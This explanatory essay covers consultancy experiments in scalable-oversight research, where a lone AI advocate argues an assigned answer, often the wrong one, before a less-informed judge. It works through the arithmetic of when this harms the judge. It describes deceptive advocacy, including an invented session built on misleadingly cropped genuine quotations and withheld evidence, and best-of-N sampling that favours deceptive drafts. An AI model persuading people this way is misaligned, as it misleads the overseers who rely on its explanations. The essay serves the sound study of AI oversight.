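# Whether one persuasive advocate leaves a judge worse off than no help

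## Judges, lone advocates and the score a judge reaches alone

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people who check their work. Much of the research on it concerns training. Companies commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to write answers that score well. The method depends on people being able to tell a true answer from a false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where people cannot do this, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The same difficulty arises after training, because anyone who asks a chatbot a question they cannot answer themselves has to decide whether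 to believe the answer based largely on the chatbot's own explanation.

In an experiment called consultancy, a lone advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer to a question before a judge who knows less, with no opponent present. The consultant may be an AI model or a person, and the judge may be a person or a weaker model. The judge then picks an answer, and researchers count how often the pick is right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation with the same structure.

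Two claims about these experiments circulate together: that judges become less accurate as the advocate becomes more persuasive, and that they end up less accurate than they would have been with no advocate. Either claim can be true without the other.

### Where the set-up comes from

Consultancy began as a comparison for debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before the same judge. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, a debater who makes false claims will lose to an opponent who exposes them, and training systems to win debates should push them towards the truth.

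Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether debate helps a judge, and how much of any help comes from having an opponent. They compared debate with a single advocate, keeping the other conditions as similar as they could. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, so they gave the lone advocate 1,500 to keep the amount of reading the same. Some advocates were GPT-4, and others were people, mostly students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems that argue well.

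The experiment also needs an information gap, something the advocate can see or work out and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues created one using old science-fiction stories and questions about them from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Only the advocate read the story, and the stories were obscure enough that general knowledge was almost no use to the judge. The advocate could quote short passages, and the software marked each genuine quotation as verbatim, so the judge could trust the wording of a quotation but not the advocate's choice of what to quote.

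### One session, step by step

The experimenter takes a question with two answers, one right and one wrong. In the story experiments, the wrong one is usually the "best distractor", the wrong answer that earlier readers of the story picked as the most tempting. The experimenter gives the advocate one of the answers to defend and instructs it to make the best case it can, support that case with quotations, and never concede. The judge sees the question and both answers, and knows that the advocate may be defending the wrong one.

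The advocate then makes an opening argument, the judge replies with questions or doubts, the advocate answers, and so on. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) fixed the length at three rounds and 900 words in all. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop but deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round, and sessions averaged about four rounds. At the end the judge picks an answer and says how confident they are.

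In an invented session, a judge must decide why Hobbs, an inventor in a story, takes an axe to his own weather machine. Answer A is that he wanted to keep the army from seizing it. Answer B, which the story supports, is that he wanted to hide the fact that it had never worked. The advocate is assigned A and opens by quoting a sentence about a colonel's car parked at the gate that morning. The judge, who started at even odds, asks whether Hobbs ever says he would resist. The advocate quotes him as saying, "They'll have it over my dead body." The quotation is genuine, but the advocate leaves out the line before it, which makes plain that Hobbs is talking about his creditors. The judge then asks for the best evidence for B. In its last turn, the advocate offers an assistant's complaint about odd readings and blames a cheap thermometer, but doesn't mention the chapter in which Hobbs fakes a rainstorm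 with a fire hose. The judge settles on A, the wrong answer, at 75%.

An honest advocate could have sent much the same three messages about a story in which the army really was the reason. Khan and colleagues observe that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge can hardly tell whether none exists or the advocate is withholding it.

Teams have varied almost every part of this procedure. Khan and colleagues ran a version in which a language model asked the questions and a human judge only read the finished transcript. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a version in which the judge asks no questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept the hidden text for some tasks and dropped it for others, such as mathematics and logic problems, where the advocate's only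 advantage is that it is the stronger model.

### Why the advocate defends the wrong answer half the time

Michael and colleagues had the advocate defend the wrong answer half the time, though nobody would release an assistant with such instructions. One of their two purposes was to simulate a worst case of RLHF. A model that learns from human approval may come to mislead people without anyone intending it, for example by telling them what they already believe. An experimenter cannot count on this happening during a study, but assigning the wrong answer produces the behaviour directly.

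They also wanted a fair comparison with debate. A debate always has one right side and one wrong side, so a judge who learns nothing from it has even odds of choosing correctly. If the advocate were right 80% of the time, a judge could score 80% by always agreeing, and the score would reflect the advocate's record more than the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad. If the advocate is right half the time, a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

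For model judges, Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the advocate arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and averaged the judge's accuracy over the two. They gave the advocate identical instructions both times and never told it which answer was wrong. Models trained with RLHF often give up a position once they learn it is false, and admitting this would reveal the answer to the judge. A human judge's first session on a question would influence a second, so for human judges they chose the advocate's side at random in each session. They did not balance the sides for each judge, because a person who had agreed with several advocates in a row might start disagreeing just to even out the number of times they agreed and disagreed.

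In this arrangement, called assigned advocacy, the experimenter decides which answer the advocate defends. The dishonest share is the fraction of cases in which the advocate argues for the wrong answer, here one half. Researchers call an advocate with the wrong answer "dishonest" even if it had no choice. In chosen advocacy, or "open consultancy", the advocate defends the answer it would give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats chosen advocacy as the cleaner comparison.

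### Three reference scores

A judge's accuracy with an advocate means little by itself. A score of 65% is an improvement for a judge who would otherwise have been guessing, but a decline for one who would have scored 80% alone. Researchers therefore compare it with two other scores.

The lower one is normally unaided accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right with no advocate. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it question answering without the article. In both cases the judge sees the question and the two answers and nothing else. The upper score belongs to a judge who sees all the evidence, which in the story experiments means reading the story. Khan and colleagues use a formula from earlier work to place the judge with an advocate on the scale between them:

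performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the advocate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with all the evidence − unaided accuracy)

Suppose a judge scores 50% alone and 90% with the full text. If the judge scores 60% with an advocate, the advocate has recovered 10 points of the 40-point gap, a fraction of 0.25. If the judge scores 45% with an advocate, the fraction is −0.125. A negative value means net harm, because the judge is less accurate with the advocate than alone on the same kind of questions.

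The main studies measure a judge's unaided score in different ways, and the differences matter for any claim that a lone advocate leaves the judge worse off than no help.

Michael and colleagues ran no sessions without an expert. They compared their judges with chance, 50%, which is reasonable because judges began 91% of debates with odds between 45% and 55%. To estimate the upper score, they asked debaters, who had read the stories, whether the answer marked as correct really was correct, and got about 92.5%.

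Khan and colleagues tested human judges with no transcript to read, who scored 60%. That is 10 points above chance on stories they had never seen, presumably because the wording of the answers hints at which one is right. The score comes from only 24 questions, compared with 47 in the main test, so a single question that every judge happens to guess right, instead of half of them, raises it by two points. To get the upper score, they gave model judges the full text. For human judges, they used the 89% that readers with access to the text had scored on QuALITY's hard questions, and expected the true figure to be at least that high.

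When no text is hidden, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics and logic tasks, a judge working alone already sees all the material. There is no article to hand over and therefore no upper score, so the judge's unaided accuracy is the only baseline.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the session, rather than running a separate test. Comparing the same person on the same question avoids mismatched sets of questions, but someone who has just committed to an answer could be slower to change it. Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so the starting score partly reflects that arrangement and is not a measure of what the public knows.

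### Falling accuracy and net harm

The win rate measures persuasiveness by how often the judge picks the answer the advocate argued for, right or wrong. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive for studying oversight, where the difficulty is that nobody may know them.

A judge's accuracy can fall as advocates become more persuasive, measured by win rate, even if every advocate helps. Whether an advocate does net harm depends on the score the judge would reach alone. Suppose three advocates have win rates of 55%, 65% and 75%, and a judge scores 80%, 72% and 64% with them. If the judge would score 50% alone, all three advocates help, and the most persuasive one adds 14 points. If the judge would score 70% alone, the first two help and the third does net harm.

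A judge can also be worse off with an advocate than alone even if accuracy does not fall as advocates become more persuasive. For example, a judge might score 85% alone and 80% with every advocate, however persuasive.

Real data can also separate the claims. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as advocates grew more persuasive, but their judges still did better with an advocate than alone. The stories were hidden from the judges, and a judge who starts near 50% has little accuracy to lose. A judge who would have scored 85% alone could lose much more, even to an advocate who is not especially persuasive.

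## The arithmetic of when an advocate helps or harms

Four proportions determine whether a lone advocate raises a judge's score or does net harm:

- d, the dishonest share, is how often the advocate argues for the wrong answer.
- h is how often the judge picks correctly when the advocate is right.
- g is how often the judge picks correctly when the advocate is wrong.
- b is the judge's unaided accuracy.

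The judge's accuracy with the advocate, A, is an average of h and g, weighted by how often the advocate is right and how often it is wrong:

A = (1 − d)h + dg

The win rate, W, comes from the same numbers. When the advocate is right, a judge who picks correctly has also picked the advocate's answer, so the advocate wins a fraction h of those cases. When the advocate is wrong and there are only two answers, it wins whenever the judge makes a mistake, which is a fraction 1 − g:

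W = (1 − d)h + d(1 − g)

With three or more answers, a judge could reject the advocate's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so 1 − g would overstate how often the advocate wins.

Net harm means that A is less than b. Since A can also be written as h − d(h − g), and h is normally larger than g, net harm occurs when

d > (h − b) / (h − g)

The fraction on the right is the break-even dishonest share. Its numerator, h − b, is what the judge gains over working alone when the advocate is right. Its denominator adds b − g, what the judge loses when the advocate is wrong. An advocate that helps a lot when right and misleads only a little when wrong can be wrong often before the judge would do better alone. If g is at least b, the judge does no worse than alone even when the advocate is wrong, so no dishonest share causes net harm. If h is below b, even an advocate that is always right leaves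 the judge worse off, which might happen if its arguments were clumsy enough to put the judge off the correct answer.

Suppose a judge picks correctly 95% of the time when the advocate is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If the advocate is wrong in half the cases, the judge's accuracy with the advocate is A = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65. A judge who would score 60% alone gains five percentage points, and one who would score 85% alone loses twenty. The advocate leaves the weaker judge worse off if it is wrong in more than 0.35 / 0.60, or about 58%, of cases. For the stronger judge, the threshold is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%.

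| Dishonest share d | Accuracy with the advocate | Change if b = 60% | Change if b = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | +35 points | +10 points |
| 0.10 | 89% | +29 | +4 |
| 0.17 | 85% | +25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 65% | +5 | −20 |
| 0.58 | 60% | 0 | −25 |
| 0.75 | 50% | −10 | −35 |

The table holds h and g fixed while d changes, which is a strong assumption. A judge who learns that the advocate is nearly always right will probably agree with it more readily, which raises h and lowers g. The mix of questions may also change, because an advocate that chooses its own answer is likely to be wrong mostly on hard questions. The judge's g on those questions may differ from the g measured in an experiment that assigns wrong answers at random. So h and g measured at d = 1/2 give only a rough forecast for d = 0.1.

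### What a high win rate implies

If an advocate wins every case, the judge is always correct when the advocate is right and never correct when the advocate is wrong. Then h = 1 and g = 0, so A = 1 − d. When d = 1/2, accuracy is exactly 50%, however much the judge knew beforehand.

Less extreme win rates also limit accuracy. With d = 1/2, the two formulas become A = (h + g)/2 and W = (h + 1 − g)/2, and adding them gives A + W = h + 1/2. Since h cannot exceed 1,

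A ≤ 1.5 − W

When the advocate is wrong half the time, an 80% win rate limits the judge to at most 70% accuracy, and a 90% win rate to at most 60%. Net harm is therefore certain once the win rate exceeds 1.5 − b, where b is the judge's accuracy alone. That threshold is 65% for a judge who would score 85% alone, 90% for one who would score 60%, and 100%, which no advocate can exceed, for one who would only be guessing. Net harm can also occur at lower win rates, because h is usually below 1.

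You can tell very little about a judge's accuracy from an advocate's win rate near 50%. If the advocate argues for the right one of two answers half the time, a judge who is always right and a judge who is always wrong will both agree with the advocate half the time.

### When more persuasion lowers accuracy

Making an advocate more persuasive usually raises h, because the judge accepts more of its correct arguments, and lowers g, because the judge also accepts more of its wrong ones. Both changes raise the advocate's win rate, but the rise in h increases accuracy and the fall in g reduces it.

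Suppose that training raises h from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers g from 0.50 to 0.35. Accuracy changes by

(1 − d) × 0.05 − d × 0.15 = 0.05 − 0.20d

In this example, accuracy falls whenever d is above 0.25. When the advocate is wrong half the time, the win rate rises from 70% to 80% but accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. When it is wrong one time in ten, the win rate rises from 86% to 92% and accuracy rises from 86% to 89%. In general, more persuasion lowers accuracy when d is greater than the rise in h divided by the sum of the rise in h and the fall in g. If training only makes the advocate better at defending wrong answers, accuracy falls whenever d is above zero. If it only makes correct explanations clearer, accuracy rises whenever d is below one.

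This threshold doesn't include the judge's unaided accuracy, so whether the same training also leaves the judge worse off than no help depends on how accurate that judge is alone. When the advocate is wrong half the time, a judge who would score 68% alone scores 70% with the less persuasive version and 65% with the more persuasive one.

Training an advocate to be more persuasive can also remove net harm. Suppose the judge would score 85% alone and the advocate is wrong 15% of the time. Before training, the judge's score with the advocate, summed over the cases where the advocate is right and those where it is wrong, is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 84%, a point worse than alone. After training, it is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 86%, a point better. The stronger advocate misleads the judge more often when it is wrong, but it is right often enough to make up for this.

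### Following or ignoring the advocate

So far h and g have been fixed error rates. A judge can also choose how far to trust the advocate. In the simplest case, the judge knows which answer the advocate defends and ignores its arguments.

Suppose the judge is right on 70% of questions, the advocate is right on 80%, and the two are independent, meaning that the advocate is equally likely to be right whether or not the judge is. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. Only the advocate is right on 24, and only the judge is right on 14. When they agree, the judge has no reason to change the answer. When they disagree, following the advocate gets 24 questions right and keeping the original answer gets 14, so the judge should follow the advocate and will then score 80%.

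In symbols, following the advocate on disagreements gets a fraction (1 − d)(1 − b) of all questions right, and sticking gets db. Following is better when

(1 − d)(1 − b) > db

Multiplying out the left side gives 1 − d − b + db, and the db cancels. The judge should follow the advocate only if

1 − d > b

or in words, only if the advocate is right more often than the judge is. The break-even formula gives the same rule. A judge who always follows has h = 1 and g = 0, and the break-even share is then 1 − b.

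Always following the advocate beats judging alone whenever the advocate is right more often, even if their errors aren't independent. If both tend to fall for the same wrong answers, they might both be right on 65 of 100 questions and both wrong on 15, with only the advocate right on 15 and only the judge right on 5. Following the advocate then gives 80 correct answers, compared with 70 for the judge alone. Independence matters once the judge feels surer of some answers than of others, because the judge can then follow the advocate only when unsure. Suppose the judge is 99% reliable on half the questions and 55% reliable on the rest, for an average of 77%, and the advocate is right 80% of the time on both halves. Following the advocate on every question gives 80%, and following only on the uncertain half gives 89.5%. But if the advocate were right 95% of the time on the half the judge finds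 easy and 65% on the other half, still averaging 80%, following only on the uncertain half would give 82%.

When an experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time, d = 0.5. A judge who does better than guessing should then never switch merely because the advocate takes the other side. The advocate can only help through what it says, such as a quotation that would be hard to find if its answer were wrong. Accuracy is above 50% only if h is greater than 1 − g, that is, if the judge agrees with right advocates more often than with wrong ones. The judge with h = 0.95 and g = 0.35 agrees with 95% of right advocates and 65% of wrong ones, which gives advocates an 80% win rate. A judge who agreed with 80% of both would produce the same win rate but be right only half the time.

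*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this distinction to study people who receive advice from AI. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, separate from their ability to tell good recommendations from bad. It compares people's results with the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and splits the shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to distinguish good recommendations from bad. The two losses need different remedies. A warning could help a judge who agrees too often with an advocate that is wrong half the time, but it does little for one who cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, except persuade them to ignore both.

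### The cost of misplaced trust

The follow-or-ignore rule only helps a judge who has the right value of d. Suppose a judge would score 70% alone and believes that the advocate is right 90% of the time, when in truth it is right only 50% of the time. Because 0.9 is more than 0.7, the judge follows the advocate in every disagreement. With independence, 100 questions divide as follows:

| | Advocate right | Advocate wrong |
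|---|---|---|
| Judge right alone | 35 | 35 |
| Judge wrong alone | 15 | 15 |

The judge and the advocate disagree on 50 of 100 questions. On those 50, the judge gives up 35 correct answers and gains 15, so accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. The judge expected 90% and has no reason to suspect a problem until somebody checks the answers.

The judge does worse than it could when its trust in the advocate is on the wrong side of the threshold. Believing that the advocate is right 71% of the time does as much damage here as believing 90%, because either belief leads the judge to follow the advocate every time. A judge who believes the advocate is right half the time, when it is really right 90% of the time, ignores it and scores 70%. That is 20 points lower than the judge could score, but no worse than with no advocate. Distrust causes net harm only if it is strong enough to make the judge choose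 against the advocate's answer. A judge who scores 70% alone and believes that the advocate is wrong 90% of the time would reject its answer even when they agreed. If the advocate were in fact right 90% of the time, the judge would score 10%.

### Why a well-informed judge cannot lose on average

A judge who knows the advocate's habits and weighs its arguments correctly in light of them cannot score worse on average than with no advocate. Such a judge could ignore the arguments and score b, so the best way of using them must score at least b on average.

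In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that someone who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why a bettor should prefer a horse's probability of winning given the jockey's name and much else to its probability given the jockey's name alone. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

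Good's proof covers any set of choices and payoffs. For a judge who scores one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, it needs only one quantity, P(x, m), the probability that x is the right answer and that the advocate sends message m. A judge who hears nothing has to pick one answer for every case. The best pick is the answer with the highest total, so the score is

max over x of [ sum over m of P(x, m) ]

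A judge who hears the message can pick a different answer for each one, and scores

sum over m of [ max over x of P(x, m) ]

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because choosing the best answer for each message does at least as well as using the same answer for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing tax regimes to maximize total net income. The government does at least as well by picking the best regime for each state as by imposing one regime on all of them.

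An invented example shows how the proof applies to an advocate. Before hearing anything, a judge thinks answer A is 70% likely and B 30%. The experimenter assigns the advocate a side by coin toss. When the advocate has the right answer, it finds a strong quotation 80% of the time, and when it has the wrong answer it finds one 40% of the time. The judge knows all of this. In 100 such cases, the numbers come out like this:

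| What the judge hears | A is right | B is right | Best pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong quotation for A | 28 | 6 | A |
| Weak argument for A | 7 | 9 | B |
| Strong quotation for B | 14 | 12 | A |
| Weak argument for B | 21 | 3 | A |

Picking the better answer in each row gets 28 + 9 + 14 + 21 = 72 cases right, compared with 70 for a judge who always picks A. The whole gain comes from the weak arguments for A. An advocate with the right answer usually has a stronger argument, so a weak one for A makes B slightly more likely than A. The other three messages don't change the judge's pick. This fits Good's theorem, in which evidence brings a strict gain only if some possible result would change the choice.

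Now suppose the judge takes strong quotations at face value, picks whichever answer they support, and falls back on A when the argument is weak. This judge gets 28 + 7 + 12 + 21 = 68 cases right, two fewer than with no advocate. The advocate and its messages are the same as before. The whole loss comes from the third row, where the judge treats a strong quotation for B as better evidence than it is.

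Good's theorem concerns what people should expect given their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a bettor who can listen to a free racing tip. Even if the tipster is unreliable, listening can't lower the bettor's expected winnings as long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, though the tip may still mislead. The theorem also holds for the judge with misplaced trust, who expects to score 90% by following the advocate, compared with 70% alone, but scores 50%.

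Hosiasson's paper contains a version that fits an experiment better. Torsell distinguishes two arguments in it, both about a series of bets. In the first, more information never lowers actual winnings, provided the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen. The second doesn't need that assumption, but its conclusion covers only the winnings the bettor expects. A claim that a lone advocate cannot lower a judge's measured accuracy needs the first argument, with its stronger assumption.

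### Advocates who choose what to show

A racing tipster in Good's framework is a source of information, whereas a lone advocate wants the judge to pick a particular answer and chooses what to reveal accordingly. Economists have studied whether a rational person can still safely rely on such a source.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

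If 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, a judge with no investigation acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so the judge convicts all 60.

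With the prosecutor, the judge convicts 60 defendants instead of none but is no more accurate. Convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number as without a prosecutor. In the notation used for advocates, the prosecutor argues for the wrong verdict 70% of the time, h is 1 and g is 4/7. The break-even share is 0.30 / 0.43, or 0.70, so the prosecutor is exactly at the point beyond which an advocate does net harm.

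The prosecutor has to stop there because the judge knows the method. If the investigation incriminated even one more innocent person, an incriminated defendant would be more likely innocent than guilty, and the judge would acquit everyone. If the judge instead took incriminating results at face value, the prosecutor could design an investigation that incriminated everybody, and the judge would convict all 100 and be right 30% of the time.

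The example depends on the prosecutor having to disclose whatever the investigation finds. An advocate who reads a whole story and quotes three sentences from it has no such duty. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study persuaders who can only make verifiable claims but may stay silent. Their setup is close to the experiments in which software marks genuine quotations. They conclude that a decision-maker may not need competing parties to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and what the interested party wants.

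Such a decision-maker assumes that withheld evidence is unfavourable. Suppose a drug company runs ten trials and publishes six good results. A regulator who knows there were ten can assume the other four went badly. The company then gains nothing by hiding a mediocre result, because the regulator will treat it as a bad one. This depends on the regulator knowing the number of trials, and a judge in the story experiments has no such count to compare with the advocate's quotations.

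Milgrom and Roberts add that if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even competition between interested parties is not generally enough, unless their interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate relies on this exception, since each debater wins only if the other loses.

Being free to hide evidence can also hurt a persuader if the audience is rational. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then privately run more and disclose only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this, and the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively after its best public experiment, the sender does worse than if it had to reveal everything. A judge who rightly suspects that a sender may be hiding results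 discounts what the sender shows, which hurts honest senders too.

### What the theory asks of a judge

All of these results concern an idealised judge. Kamenica (2019) limits the theory to decision-makers who understand how information is produced and respond to it rationally, and real judges fall short of this in several ways.

To discount an advocate's claims correctly, a judge has to know how often advocates are dishonest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a firm that reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader has replaced it with the leader's own message. The firm knows how likely this is, so it can discount every report by the right amount. Researchers may tell judges in an experiment that the advocate is wrong half the time, but a chatbot's users get no such figure for the question they have just asked. Even when theorists weaken their assumptions,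 they may still leave the judge well informed. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor is inexperienced, but the judge still knows the prior probability of guilt.

Beyond that single number, the judge needs some idea of how likely each argument would be if the advocate's answer were right and how likely if it were wrong. In the worked example, these probabilities were 80% and 40% for a strong quotation, but real arguments can take countless forms. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an economist new to AI alignment connects Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with the dangers of persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion is that even listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A judge can still reason roughly by asking whether a dishonest advocate could easily have produced the same argument, but a rough answer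 does not rule out net harm.

The judge also has to process the evidence properly. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos (1989), who showed that free information can leave people worse off if they take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully, cling to their beliefs or fail to imagine possibilities. An advocate has reason to exploit most of these weaknesses. In the quotation example, taking signals at face value was enough to turn a two-point gain into a two-point loss.

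Ahmed and Salow argue that even people free of those faults can be worse off for looking if they can't tell exactly what they have seen. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance tells you the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone then asks whether the number is odd or even. Two of your three candidates are even, so you say even, and you are wrong. The same thing happens at every position, because odd numbers have even neighbours and even numbers have odd ones, so looking cuts your chance of being right from 50% to zero.

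The result depends on spreading belief evenly over the three positions. Ahmed and Salow discuss the objection that someone who put 80% on the middle one would answer correctly. They also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a person can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. The clock is an unusual case, and a judge reading an argument is more likely to go wrong by trusting it too much. Still, it shows that true but incomplete information can make someone less accurate on a particular question.

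Finally, the judge must still be able to ignore the advocate and lose nothing by doing so. Good's theorem leaves out the time and effort of gathering evidence, but reading several rounds of argument takes both. The theorem also assumes that the judge can return to the answer that the original evidence supported. After ten minutes reading a persuasive case for B, a judge may no longer be able to reconstruct why A had seemed likelier, and so can't fall back on b.

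## What happens as the advocate is made more persuasive

The claim that judges become less accurate as a lone advocate becomes more persuasive goes back to Khan and colleagues, who published it in February 2024 and revised the paper that July. They were mainly interested in debate, and wanted to know whether judges would still find the right answer as models got better at arguing. To test this, they made the models of the day more persuasive in steps and recorded how often judges were right at each step. They did the same with lone advocates for comparison. The lone-advocate runs took place in the first week of January 2024 and used models such as GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which newer models have since superseded.

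### The questions and the advocate's turn

The questions were about QuALITY stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or very roughly 5,000 words. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and agreed it was unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds answered it correctly. Each question therefore had a clear right answer and a wrong one that could fool someone who had seen only part of the story. A judge who sees only the passages an advocate quotes is in a similar position to the 45-second readers.

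Software checks each quotation by searching the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge model needed explicit instructions to trust only the quotations that passed. With the first wording of those instructions, it accepted invented quotations as readily as real ones.

Before each of its three turns, the advocate writes notes that the judge never sees. Its instructions tell it to use the notes to restate its side, remind itself how important it is not to concede, plan an argument and pick the best quotations. On later turns, the instructions tell it to answer the judge's questions in whatever way most supports its side.

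### Best-of-N sampling

Khan and colleagues made the advocate more persuasive without retraining the models, mostly through best-of-N sampling. At each turn, the advocate writes N drafts, and software removes the private notes and checks the quotations. A preference model then reads each draft and predicts which answer is correct by giving a single letter, A or B. Like the judge, this model has not read the story. The draft's score is the log probability the model gives to the letter the advocate is defending. The highest-scoring draft goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the others.

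In one of their example debates, the advocate had to argue that a story's narrator does not admire a man who claims to be from an Earth-like planet. GPT-4-Turbo gave the advocate's answer a 99.98% probability of being correct with one draft and about 95% with another, so the first draft was chosen. A preference model without the story can't check either draft against the plot, so it rewards whatever would convince a reader who knows as little as the judge does.

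Suppose that one draft in twenty uses an especially misleading combination of genuine quotations. An advocate that writes a single draft will use that combination 5% of the time. If it writes sixteen, at least one will contain the combination 56% of the time, and the preference model will pick that draft if it is the most convincing. But best-of-16 can only choose among drafts the model already writes, so a trick that appears in one draft in a thousand can appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 turns.

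When the advocate wrote more than one draft, Khan and colleagues increased the randomness of its writing so that the drafts would differ. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off beyond sixteen drafts.

### Critique and refinement

Their other method was critique and refinement. A critic model that has read the story writes several criticisms of the advocate's draft. A preference model scores each criticism by how much it would help the advocate, and the advocate rewrites its argument using the highest-scoring one. The critic might point out that the advocate has repeated a quotation, misquoted the text or overlooked a passage that supports its side. If no passage supports that side, the critic is instructed to help build an argument without quotations.

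Criticising and rewriting a draft made advocates more persuasive than using a single unrevised draft, but less persuasive than best-of-N, which means writing several drafts and using the best. Combining the two methods didn't help either, given the same amount of computation. Four drafts, eight criticisms and four rewrites take sixteen model calls, and best-of-N with sixteen drafts did better. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

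### Measuring win rate

GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting transcripts, and Khan and colleagues averaged each advocate's win rate over the right and wrong answers it defended.

Length could have distorted this measure, because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. In early experiments, critique and refinement raised win rates but also made arguments longer, and Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra length had caused the gain. So they asked lone advocates for about 200 words a turn and rejected drafts shorter than 140 words or longer than 300, generating three times as many drafts as they needed so that enough would remain.

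Concessions were a more serious problem, because advocates with the wrong answer often conceded even when told not to, which made the judge look accurate. One small change to the lone advocate's instructions led it to concede on an extra 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues therefore chose the wording with the highest win rate rather than the highest accuracy.

### Why accuracy fell

As the number of drafts (N) increased, lone advocates won more often and the judge became less accurate. The same relationship appeared in a larger set that included advocates using critique and refinement. When Khan and colleagues plotted advocates of right and wrong answers separately, they found that the extra drafts helped those defending wrong answers more.

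When the advocate argues for the right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's accuracy is the average of h, its accuracy when the advocate is right, and g, its accuracy when the advocate is wrong. Making the advocate more persuasive therefore lowers overall accuracy exactly when it lowers g by more than it raises h. The fall in accuracy needs no explanation beyond why persuasiveness helps advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones.

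Khan and colleagues attribute the larger gain for advocates of the wrong answer to RLHF, which leaves models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones. An advocate of the right answer is already near its best with one draft, while an advocate of the wrong answer has more room to improve, and extra drafts let it try deceptive approaches. Their debate data offer some support for this, since the preference model's scores varied much more among sixteen drafts for the wrong answer than among sixteen for the right one. Picking the best draft helps more when most are poor and a few are convincing than when all are about equally good.

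In debate, the same methods had the opposite effect and made judges more accurate. Both sides became more persuasive, but those defending the right answer gained more.

### Still better than no advocate

For the comparison with unaided judges, Khan and colleagues used their most persuasive advocate, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The scores were:

| Judge | Alone | With a lone advocate | With a debate | With the full story |
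|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Both kinds of judge scored higher with the lone advocate than without it. The human judges gained 18 points, while the model judge gained only six, or just under three of the 47 questions in the main test. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions and again found the judges more accurate with a lone advocate than alone. Of the gap between scores without help and scores with the full story, the lone advocate closed about 13% for the model judge and up to 62% for the human judges.

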